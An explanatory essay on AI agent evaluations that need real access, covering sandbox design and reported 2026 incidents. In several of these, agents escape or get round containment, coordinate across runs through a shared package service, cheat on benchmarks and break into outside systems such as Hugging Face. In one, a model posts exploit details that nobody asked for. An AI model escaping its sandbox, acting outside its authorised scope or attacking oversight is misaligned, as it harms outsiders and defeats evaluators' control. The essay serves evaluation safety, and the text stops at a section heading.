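# When testing an AI system means giving it real access

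## Why some tests need real access

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Before releasing a model, its developer runs evaluations, which are planned tests of what the model can do or tends to do. National institutes and private firms also run them, as third-party evaluators. Much of this work needs only a question and a marked answer. But some abilities appear only when the tester gives the agent the permission, tool or network connection they depend on, and the agent's actions in the test then have effects outside it. For example, an email the agent sends reaches whoever owns the address, and anyone can download a program it posts on a public site.

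*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists harm during the evaluation itself among the hazards of testing for dangerous abilities. Its example comes from the testing of OpenAI's GPT-4, when the Alignment Research Center used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. It warns that, in the extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself could end with the model doing so. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity evaluations had acted on outsiders or their systems.

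### Capability and affordance

A capability is something an agent is able to do, while an affordance is something its surroundings let it do, such as run code, send email or reach the internet. For example, an agent might need to analyse a data file with a software library that isn't installed on its machine. With a network connection, it downloads the library, runs the analysis and returns a result. Without one, it gets stuck at the download or spends its time writing a poor substitute. A tester who saw only the disconnected attempt might wrongly blame a lack of skill, even though the model is the same in both cases and only the affordance differs.

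The use of the word "affordances" in AI auditing goes back to *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written in 2023 by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. The paper divides capabilities into three kinds according to the affordances they presuppose. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position. If a model knows how to browse the web but has no connection, browsing is one of its absolute capabilities but not one of its contextual ones. The paper illustrates reachable capabilities with an imagined case in which GPT-4 fails to add two six-digit numbers unaided,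 then uses a web browser to find a calculator.

Let C(A) be the set of behaviours open to a system with affordances A. Adding affordances can add behaviours to C(A) but never remove them, while the system's absolute capabilities, the union of C(A) over every possible A, stay fixed. A test with affordances A can prove that the agent has an ability if the agent displays it. If the agent fails, the test suggests at most that the ability lies outside C(A), and only if the testers drew out the agent's best effort. The failure is not evidence of what the same agent could do with more access.

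Papers define "capability" differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses it in the Apollo sense, where capability limits what a system can do and affordances partly determine how close it gets to that limit. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) takes its definition of "affordance" from Gaver (1991) and uses "capability" only for actions that a system can carry out with the tools and resources it has access to, so under this definition disconnecting the network removes a capability.

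### What a written test leaves out

The simplest test of a language model has a prompt, a response and a rule for grading the response. This works well for testing knowledge, such as whether a model can list sensible steps for repairing a failing server. It is harder to test whether an agent can carry out the repair, because the right second step depends on what its first command did to the server. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that agents change their environment and adapt as they go, so mistakes can spread and compound.

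An agent can do well on written questions about single steps and still often fail to complete a long task. Suppose a task has fifty steps and an agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If it could never repair an error, it would complete about 36 per cent of its attempts (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Real agents repair some of their errors, but written answers do not show how often.

Long tasks also raise questions that nobody can write in advance. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements by the independent evaluation organisation METR, uses debugging a complex system as its typical example. Each fix reveals new problems, which make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR rates the difficulty of most of its tasks by how long they take skilled people, who generally get the same instructions and affordances as the agents. In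 May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

An agent's account of its work may also be false. In Anthropic's example, an agent can finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

Not every agent test needs real tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on agent tests that a network of national institutes ran together. For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the testers turned some chat questions ("how can I do this") into instructions ("do this for me") and supplied matching tools, all of them synthetic, which imitated actions without performing them. The testers accepted some loss of realism to avoid unforeseen effects on the world. That seems worthwhile when the question is, for example, whether an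 agent will agree to help with a fraud, since the agent's decision to call the tool is most of the evidence.

Synthetic tools become less adequate as tasks grow longer and more open-ended, because they return only what their authors foresaw. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* notes how hard it is to predict which tools an agent will need. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute connected its agents to the internet to reflect what a capable human attacker could do, which includes looking things up and downloading software along the way. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues that observing offensive ability increasingly requires tests on realistic networks. But a realistic network can still be sealed off from the internet, so a live connection is justified only if it provides something a sealed copy cannot.

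### Why evaluators switch off safeguards

Developers ship their models with safeguards, including classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests or behaviour. When an agent fails a hacking task with the classifiers on, the tester cannot easily tell whether the model lacked the skill or a classifier stopped it. Developers need to know which, because the more skilled the model is, the stronger its classifiers must be. OpenAI therefore estimates its models' maximum cyber ability without the classifiers it uses in production, and AISI, as a trusted partner of the developers, can have them disabled too. Testing with the classifiers on is also useful, but it measures what a member of the public could get out of the product. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing models both with and without such safeguards.

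Developers can switch off a model's safeguards without removing its safety training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the models involved lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring but still had their safety training. Developers sometimes go further and test "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training as well.

Anthropic writes that testing without safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained, and that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. An agent under test may therefore have fewer restraints than the product customers later use.

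### The parts of an agent test

A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task. Agents behave differently from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task. METR launches six runs per task, and AISI's July 2026 test had 122 runs across seven models. A run's *transcript* records the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. For the flight booking, it would include the search, the form the agent filled in and the closing message. Investigators depend on transcripts afterwards, and Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs.

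A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to confine what an agent can affect. If the agent deletes every file, the damage is limited to a disposable machine. The model can run elsewhere. In Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, the controlling program runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. AISI classifies isolation along three axes: the tools the agent may use, the protection of the host computer, and the systems the agent can reach over a network. Isolation can differ across these axes. In the July test, virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the internet connection stayed on.

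*Outbound access* is any route by which traffic can leave the sandbox. A direct internet connection is one such route. An internal service that fetches software packages for the agent is another, even if the sandbox has no internet connection of its own.

An agent's *scope* is the set of targets and actions that the evaluator has authorised, which may be narrower than what its outbound access lets it reach. In the AISI test that OpenAI (2026) describes, agents had live internet access so that they could download tools, but they were authorised to attack only the simulated networks. Any action beyond these was out of scope, whether or not a technical barrier blocked it.

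Cybersecurity tests often use two kinds of exercise. In a *capture-the-flag task*, the agent must break into a practice system by any method it can find and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Anthropic's cyber evaluations began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) contrasts ranges with separate challenges. On a range, the agent has to survey the network, break into one machine, gain higher privileges there and move on to others. A test can combine the two, as AISI's did by placing a final flag behind three connected environments.

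### Three routes to the outside world

An evaluator may grant real access on purpose. AISI did this in July 2026, and in 10 of 122 runs agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

Someone may leave access open by mistake. Anthropic told its agents that they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests, had left one open. Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

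The agent may also defeat a control that was working as designed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got around their isolation from the internet in July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Only OpenAI's case was a sandbox escape in the strict sense, though press and public may call all three an "escape". AISI stressed that its agents had not broken out of anything, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes a connection left open through misconfiguration from one that the tester supplied deliberately. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stronger containment would not have helped an evaluator who had decided to grant access, and a decision to keep the internet off does not help if nobody checks that it is off. The routes can also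 overlap. OpenAI's agents got out through a service that the company had provided so that they could install software, so a narrow grant of access led to much wider access.

### When a test becomes a deployment

Shevlane and colleagues define deployment in the ordinary way, as making a model available for use, in a product or to other software developers. None of the 2026 tests was a deployment by that definition. But people treat deployment as dangerous because it exposes the outside world to the model, and a test can do the same. Sharkey and colleagues argued that the distinction between training and deployment matters for risk only because it tracks, imperfectly, the affordances a system has.

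On that reasoning, a test is in effect a deployment once the agent's actions can change things that belong to people who did not agree to take part, such as their accounts, code, data or working time. METR's paid professionals have agreed to take part, whereas the TaskRabbit worker received deceptive messages. A test becomes a deployment in this sense when the agent can post to public web pages rather than only read them, even if it never posts, because the evaluator is relying on the agent's choices to protect outsiders.

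What an agent can change depends on its skill as well as its settings, so a sandbox that holds one model may fail to hold a stronger successor. Sharkey and colleagues illustrated this idea, which they called reachable capability, by imagining a system whose only link to the world was a terminal for talking to researchers, and which persuaded them to give it internet access. They called for risk assessments and official certification before the riskier capability tests, though only for models considerably larger than those of 2023.

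## Choosing how much access a test needs

An evaluator must first decide what the agent will be able to reach. The options range from simulated tools to an open internet connection. More access usually lets a test measure more, but it also exposes more people to the agent's mistakes. The evaluator must then decide whether to switch off the model's safeguards, which changes the risk of any given level of access.

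### From imitation tools to the open internet

In the least realistic tests, the agent's tools don't work, and a second language model makes up the output of each command. Because no commands run, the agent can't harm outsiders. Anthropic used this method in research it published in August 2026. Its researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, then tested it in simulated scenarios based partly on incidents from that summer. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including those of outsiders. None of the public models that Anthropic tried in the same cybersecurity scenarios misbehaved to that degree.

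This kind of test is evidence of what a model is inclined to do, but it is poor evidence of skill because the second model decides whether each attack succeeds. If the second model wrongly reports that a faulty exploit worked, the agent continues as though it had succeeded, when the exploit would have failed on a real machine.

In a closed practice network, or cyber range, the agent's commands run on real software but no traffic can leave. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute started to build its own ranges. A typical capture-the-flag task consisted of a few Linux containers that could all reach one another, whereas a range can include other operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, false leads and the monitoring tools that defenders use. Besides checking for the flag, the evaluator can check whether the agent copied data out and whether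 it set off an alarm. Neither check needs the internet. The need for harder tests has grown since that talk. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, and noted that even these tasks test skills in isolation.

A closed network contains only what its builders put there, and Ghanem thought good ranges were scarce because the people able to build them were busy defending real systems. Isolation can also distort how the network behaves. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, some of its most isolated sandboxes accept a connection to any port on a neighbouring machine, then cut it off if no program is listening. An agent scanning the network could conclude that every port was open, so METR tells testers to run tasks that need such a scan in a different set-up.

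The agent may also work out that it is in a test. AISI cut off an agent called OpenClaw from outside networks, except for internal proxies to language models, and asked it to learn what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. An agent that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would elsewhere. This matters more for tests of what an agent is willing to do than for tests of whether it can break into a machine.

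When a test runs on a closed network, the evaluators are the people most at risk. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) ran agents against practice targets in closed virtual machines. In one run, the agent continued from the host computer after the target was shut down, and probed other machines on the local network until the researchers noticed and stopped it.

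Internal copies of software packages or web pages remove one common reason for an agent to get stuck, but somebody has to choose what to copy, and the copies go out of date. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly this can happen. Agents did everyday tasks on the live web, such as finding a bag for under $75, and an automated judge checked their answers against the pages they cited. When the judge checked the same answers again 30 days later, the average score had fallen from 69 to 61 per cent because the pages had changed. A frozen copy of the web would have kept the score steady, but answers with outdated prices and listings would still have counted as correct. In a hacking test, a frozen copy would also lack any software flaws that researchers published after it was made.

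Whether internal copies protect outsiders depends on how the evaluator supplies them. OpenAI hosted its package service, Artifactory, on its own systems. But the service was a caching proxy that fetched packages from public registries and kept copies, so it needed an outside connection. OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents escaped through the service by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A fixed set of files on a machine with no outside connection would have closed that route, but the testers would have had to guess in advance which packages the agents would need.

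An allowlist gives the agent a live connection only to named destinations. On Hawk, METR's platform for running evaluations, sandboxes start with no internet access, and under the strict setting the tester must name each permitted host exactly. It is easy to miss one. For example, permitting one of Hugging Face's addresses doesn't permit the separate servers that deliver its files, so downloads fail until the tester adds them.

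With an allowlist, the people at risk are those who run or use the permitted sites. METR warns that some of its network settings cannot stop an agent from sending data to a permitted host, for instance by uploading a file to a package index. Such uploads can be dangerous. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model with access to the whole internet published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Another of METR's settings sends traffic through a proxy that accepts little except read requests, so an agent can copy a GitHub repository but cannot change it. The agent can still send some data out in a read request.

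Evaluators can also give the agent information from the web without connecting it to the internet. Al-Kaswan and colleagues supplied a search tool that removed references to the flag and to known solutions from its results. They found no leaks in the runs they checked by hand. A tool like this suits an agent that needs to read about a technique, but it does not help one that needs to install a large program.

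Access to the open internet also lets the agent do things that depend on live services and other people, such as opening accounts, putting files online and writing to strangers. Only this option shows whether an agent can do these things despite the defences real services use. But runs are harder to compare because the web changes between them. The agent may also find a published solution to its task. The test could harm anyone online, including people with no connection to the evaluator.

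### Switched-off safeguards as a second grant

Switching off a model's safeguards in effect gives it more access, and how much this matters depends on the access it already has. In a closed network, the missing classifier mostly affects the practice machines, but on the open internet it may have been the last safeguard that could stop an agent's bad decision from harming somebody else's server. Anthropic describes running without cyber safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations, and AISI called its combination of internet access and disabled classifiers common practice.

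Leaving the ordinary classifiers on does not solve this, because the assigned work in a hacking test is itself an attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that most classifiers flag the legitimate parts of that work along with the rest. A useful monitor would have to distinguish targets that are in scope from those that are not.

Cyber evaluations raise the risk further because, as Anthropic points out, they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. Over that many runs, rare events become likely. If each run has an independent chance p of an action against an outsider, the chance of at least one such action in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Irregular puts its incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of an incident would be 39 per cent in 5,000 runs and 86 per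 cent in 20,000. The rate in AISI's July test was far higher, at about 8 per cent of runs. The formula does not fit that test well because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber evaluations offline by default. It does not ask this of customers whose models have the safeguards on. This seems right, because a customer's agent may have both a live connection and a classifier, and an agent in an offline evaluation has neither, whereas AISI's agents had a live connection without a classifier.

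### The argument for live access

AISI and Irregular give similar reasons for allowing live access. Real attackers look things up, download tools and use online services. A model tested without these may therefore do worse than it would for a real attacker, and its developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak. Irregular writes that internet access is sometimes critical because, without it, a threat scenario loses the realism that made it worth testing.

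By contrast, most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations run without an internet connection, including ones that test whether models can find new vulnerabilities. Its August guidance makes this the default, with the model's own API as the only outside connection, but allows exceptions. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It acknowledged that it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

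The need for realism is a good reason to give a test some access, but less than AISI gave. Many of the things an attacker uses the internet for can be provided in other ways. Packages can come from an internal copy and documentation from a filtered search. AISI opened its connection for tool downloads, for which an internal copy or an allowlist might have been enough. The exceptions are using live services and deceiving real people, which are realistic because they involve outsiders who have not agreed to take part.

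Live access is also useful mainly when an agent fails offline, since an offline success already proves the ability. The transcript of a failed run may show whether the agent lacked a package, a piece of information or the skill. An evaluator could therefore start offline and add only the access that the failed runs needed. This takes longer, which matters to a firm like Irregular, whose usual turnaround is 48 to 72 hours. The evaluator could also miss an ability if the agent never tries a method because it has no connection. But starting offline avoids exposing outsiders to risk when an offline test might have been enough.

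### How access changes what a score means

An agent may score higher with internet access because it can copy answers, even if the offline test measured its ability accurately. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested an existing hacking agent with and without a web search tool on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of challenges from past competitions. With the tool, its success rate rose from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent. The researchers found 71 attempts at cheating in the logs, and in 63 of them the agent had copied the flag from an outside source.

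The figures match a pooled total for three models on 180 problems, which would make the rise about 62 extra solutions. If most of the 71 attempts succeeded, copied answers could account for the whole rise, so the result does not show how much searching would help without copying. The models were also old (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash). A stronger model might gain more from reading about a technique, or might need to read about it less.

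Closing the network does not guarantee that a score measures skill either. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges. Transcripts showed a real exploit behind only 62 to 87 per cent of recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. In other cases, the flag was exposed on the target, or the agent had inferred it or remembered it from training. Counting only the flags obtained through an exploit lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 per cent and changed the models' ranking. Agents can find an exposed flag or remember an old one even with the network closed, so evaluators need to read transcripts at every level of access.

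To learn how much a tool or type of access contributes, an evaluator has to change it while keeping the rest of the test fixed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how national institutes did this on two hacking benchmarks. They set a common baseline and then varied one thing at a time, such as removing the agent's Python tool or its command line. Evaluators could do the same with network access by running identical tasks offline, with internal copies and with an allowlist, and checking each success for copied answers. Without these steps, the difference between a score of 40 per cent offline and 60 per cent online could reflect a real gain in ability, a leaked solution or both.

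None of these scores measures the probability of a real attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, separates measures of capability from estimates of real-world risk. An open connection makes the tools and services more realistic, but the practice target may still be easier to break into than a well-defended company.

### Testing an attack on a simulated company

Some evaluations test whether an agent can compromise a company's network. One of Irregular's tests checked whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company steal data from the company's production database. The model had to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. The Last Ones is a longer test, set in a simulated corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as an attack of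 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones for scoring. The attack would take a human expert about twenty hours, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

"Can the agent compromise the company?" is really several questions, and they need different amounts of access.

| Question | Least access that could answer it | What the answer would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Will the agent agree to the attack, and will it continue after signs that it should stop? | Tool results written by another model | Whether the attack would work |
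| Can it get from the employee's account to the database with the tools supplied? | A closed practice network | Whether it could find those tools itself |
| Would the company's monitoring detect it? | A closed network with defensive tools installed | How human defenders would respond |
| Can it choose and install software that it lacks? | Internal copies of a large set of packages | Whether it could find software outside that set |
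| Can it make use of a flaw published last week? | Filtered search or an allowlist of reference sites | Whether it could find the flaw without a prepared list |
| Can it open accounts on real services, or deceive strangers? | The open internet | Little, but outsiders bear the risk |

Irregular's scenario falls mostly in the second and third rows. The target was inside the firm's own network, and the instructions gave the model the target's internal addresses. The model didn't need internet access to reach the target, and Irregular says that access was unintentional. But the fictional company happened to share its name with a real domain, and in a handful of runs models attacked that domain.

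An evaluator can also leave a question out of the test. In early 2025, AISI's ranges assumed that the attacker already had a foothold in the network, so the agent didn't need to trick an employee into giving up a password. Ghanem said the institute's cyber team had cut back on studies of targeted phishing because it considered that risk already well evidenced.

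## Building the sandbox, and how isolation has failed

The sandbox has to enforce the evaluator's limits on what an agent may reach. It usually has several layers, each of which stops a different kind of action. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI got past nearly all of these layers and broke into Hugging Face.

### What each layer should stop

The innermost layer is usually a container, which gives a program its own view of a machine's files, processes and network. Damage inside one container leaves the others intact. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel can take over the machine and everything on it. OpenAI reported that on 19 July 2026, agents used a recent but already public flaw to escape the container running one of its internal services and take control of the machine underneath.

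A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container. It has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an agent that controls the whole virtual machine still needs to exploit a flaw in the simulating software to reach the real machine. Virtual machines also use more memory and start more slowly, which matters to a company that launches many thousands of runs. One compromise is to put containers inside a virtual machine. Another is a "micro" virtual machine, which leaves out most of the simulated hardware so it starts quickly.

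Network rules limit where an agent's traffic may go. An agent with administrator rights can rewrite any rule that its own machine enforces, so a separate system should enforce the rules. OpenAI had designed its research environment this way, with the network boundary controlled separately from the container.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that control what an agent may do on the systems it can reach. If the network rules let an agent connect to a storage server, its credential determines whether it can only read the files there or can also change them and create new users. If each run has its own credential, investigators can tell afterwards which agent did what, and operators can cut off one agent without disturbing the rest.

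Shared services are programs outside the sandbox that many runs use, such as a store of software packages or a cache of web pages. With them, the agent doesn't need a direct connection to the internet. But a shared service has to accept requests from the agent, and it often has access the agent lacks. An agent that takes control of the service gains that access too.

### Why some connection stays open

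A completely sealed machine is of little use for testing an agent, because the program that controls the run has to send in commands and collect the results. The agent usually also needs software, which is hard to install in advance since a single Python library may depend on dozens of others, each in a particular version.

OpenAI used one research environment for both training and testing. Each run got a container, typically with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. Network rules varied with the work. Some runs had no internet access or tools, some could install packages, and some could fetch web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

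Packages came through Artifactory, the caching service OpenAI hosted on its own systems. OpenAI chose this arrangement partly for reliability and partly so that containers would not contact public package registries directly. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with package installation as the only permitted use of the network. This description covered what the agents were allowed to do but left out what Artifactory could reach.

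### Warning signs in training runs

The trouble began on 8 May, during training, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access and could not open them. This made the task impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to get out of the sandbox through Artifactory. The attempt failed but left a file in the service.

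Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. On 13 May, agents in other runs found notes like this one and began to add their own. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory credential to install packages, and it also let them write files. The notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board, used by agents that should have been working separately.

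By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly with information from the message board. That day, agents in unrelated research misused a web cache they had permission to use. They found access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them to create repositories on the site. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, but the cause was similar, in that OpenAI had provided a service for bringing material in and agents could also use it to act on the outside world.

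An agent may try to get round its sandbox when it cannot finish its task there. Anthropic found that, during internal use, Claude Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses, most often when it lacked the access its task required or when a fault stopped it from working.

Training can make such attempts more common. OpenAI found cases where agents earned a reward after probing or exploiting the systems around them. This behaviour increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the model most responsible for the July intrusion. A strict sandbox therefore works best when the evaluator has checked that the tasks can be completed inside it.

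### From the June compromise to the restart

The next stage came during a test on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can find and exploit software flaws. On 26 June, agents working on it gained administrator control of Artifactory. They kept control until 4 July, when heavy activity by agents brought the service down.

An alert on 5 July led OpenAI's responders to investigate. They found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and altered settings, and concluded that the compromise had reached administrator level. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and a rebuilt version came online early on 6 July. They also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted the requests agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory, and resumed its cybersecurity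 tests on 7 July.

These measures dealt with the known route to administrator rights. But the rebuilt Artifactory could still reach the internet and served many runs. The leaders of the response did not understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen some of the activity in late May. Rebuilding a service also could not undo what a model had learned. While agents had the message board and the route to the internet, OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the later activity.

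Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but agents succeeded just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the service came back. Later that day they used a different method to set up a new message board in Artifactory.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, a permitted service. The network rules had worked as designed, but they did not cover what such a service might do on the agent's behalf. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws in Artifactory.

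### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Agents in several runs were trying to cheat on the benchmark and inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and it posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its production systems, which run the live service.

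Within 13 hours of first running commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By the end of 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, taken full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the change never reached the live service.

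Two models took part. The internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, ran without its usual safeguards and played a smaller part. For example, one Sol agent repeated an exploit that another agent had developed, and a second Sol agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation, reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

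OpenAI found that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. They also launched part of the attack from an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online. Modal confirmed that its own platform's isolation had held.

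On 19 July, agents running another of OpenAI's internal models found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used it to regain administrator access. Agents also gained control of a research cluster that day and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI stopped the tests in response to an alert about unusual activity, and on 20 July it linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

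### Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. It had concluded that an autonomous agent system carried out the whole intrusion, entering through the system that processes users' datasets. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and checked that its published software was clean. By 16 July it had closed the point of entry, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

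Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. It then tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. This slowed the investigation, and staff had to switch to an open-weight model on their own machines. The attacking agents had been more dangerous because they were missing safeguards.

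The company later published a detailed timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces in part. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. The record starts two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems because they first set themselves up on a machine elsewhere. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the timeline, said the agent sent every destructive cloud command with a setting that only simulates the result.

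The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. This is weak evidence that Hugging Face's defences limited the harm, because the agents may not have been looking for anything else. They had administrator-level access to several clusters and could probably have taken or destroyed much more. An agent with a different task might have done so.

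### One credential, one service and dependent controls

Many of OpenAI's research runs shared one Artifactory credential. An agent needs only read access to a package store to install software, but this credential also let agents write, so runs that were supposed to be separate could communicate. Agents also used it as the starting point for their takeover of Artifactory in June. Separate read-only credentials would have made it easier to trace the activity to particular runs and stop only those runs, though they would not have removed the flaws in the service. OpenAI removed the shared credential before it restarted the tests, but agents needed no credential to build the second message board.

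Artifactory was also a single point of failure. It had an internet connection and accepted requests from many sandboxes, so a flaw in it could give all those sandboxes a way out. Anything agents stored there remained after their runs ended. A sandbox that starts afresh each time should limit an agent to what it can work out in one attempt, but Artifactory let agents continue from where others had stopped. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July used material from earlier runs.

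Suppose a sandbox has two barriers, and an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating each in any run. If the chances are independent and every run starts afresh, an agent gets through both about once in a million runs. If agents can save their progress, one that defeats the first barrier can leave it open for the rest, and getting through both takes only about 2,000 runs on average, 1,000 for each barrier. Two barriers that share a flaw are weaker still, because an agent that finds the flaw defeats both at once.

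OpenAI's controls were not independent. The network rules blocked direct connections from a sandbox but relied on Artifactory to refuse improper requests, so when Artifactory failed, they no longer kept agents off the internet. Monitoring was similarly exposed because the 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs several independent controls, and that evaluators should expect models to attack the controls.

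### When Anthropic asked a model to escape

Agents had shown earlier signs of looking for ways around test environments. In 2024, OpenAI reported that when a practice target failed to start, its o1 model obtained the flag through a misconfigured part of the test's container system. By 2026, models could also defeat controls that were working. On 20 July, the day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI described a separate case in which it had paused a pre-release model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

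In April 2026, Anthropic described a deliberate test of this ability in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's safety testing. The test used an early version of the model that the company was already using internally. Anthropic gave it a secured sandbox computer that could reach only a few chosen services. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test.

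The model gained broad access to the internet and sent the message. The researcher learned of its success from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its exploit on several hard-to-find but public websites. The escape and the message were part of the test, but nobody had asked for the posts, which Anthropic took to be the model's attempt to demonstrate its success.

Anthropic pointed out that the model had not fully escaped containment. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, were on a separate, better-protected system. The model did not show that it could reach them or any of Anthropic's internal systems. Without its weights, it could not have run independently of the company.

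The simulated user had asked for an escape, so the test is mainly evidence of the model's skill. Anthropic's review of several hundred thousand training transcripts provides evidence of what the model would do unasked. The model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent, which would be dozens of successes in a sample of that size. It used the same technique as in the escape test, and each time it used its access only to complete the task, for instance by downloading data that gave it a shortcut. Anthropic adjusted the model's training in response to its reckless behaviour and saw none of the most severe incidents in the final version.

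A properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches held when outside testers gave Mythos Preview a harder challenge, and the model found no new exploits. That result became less reassuring in July, when OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Both the Mythos Preview test and the Hugging Face intrusion involved environments with a narrow permitted connection, so evaluators should test such connections at least as rigorously as they test the container or virtual machine.

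### What OpenAI changed

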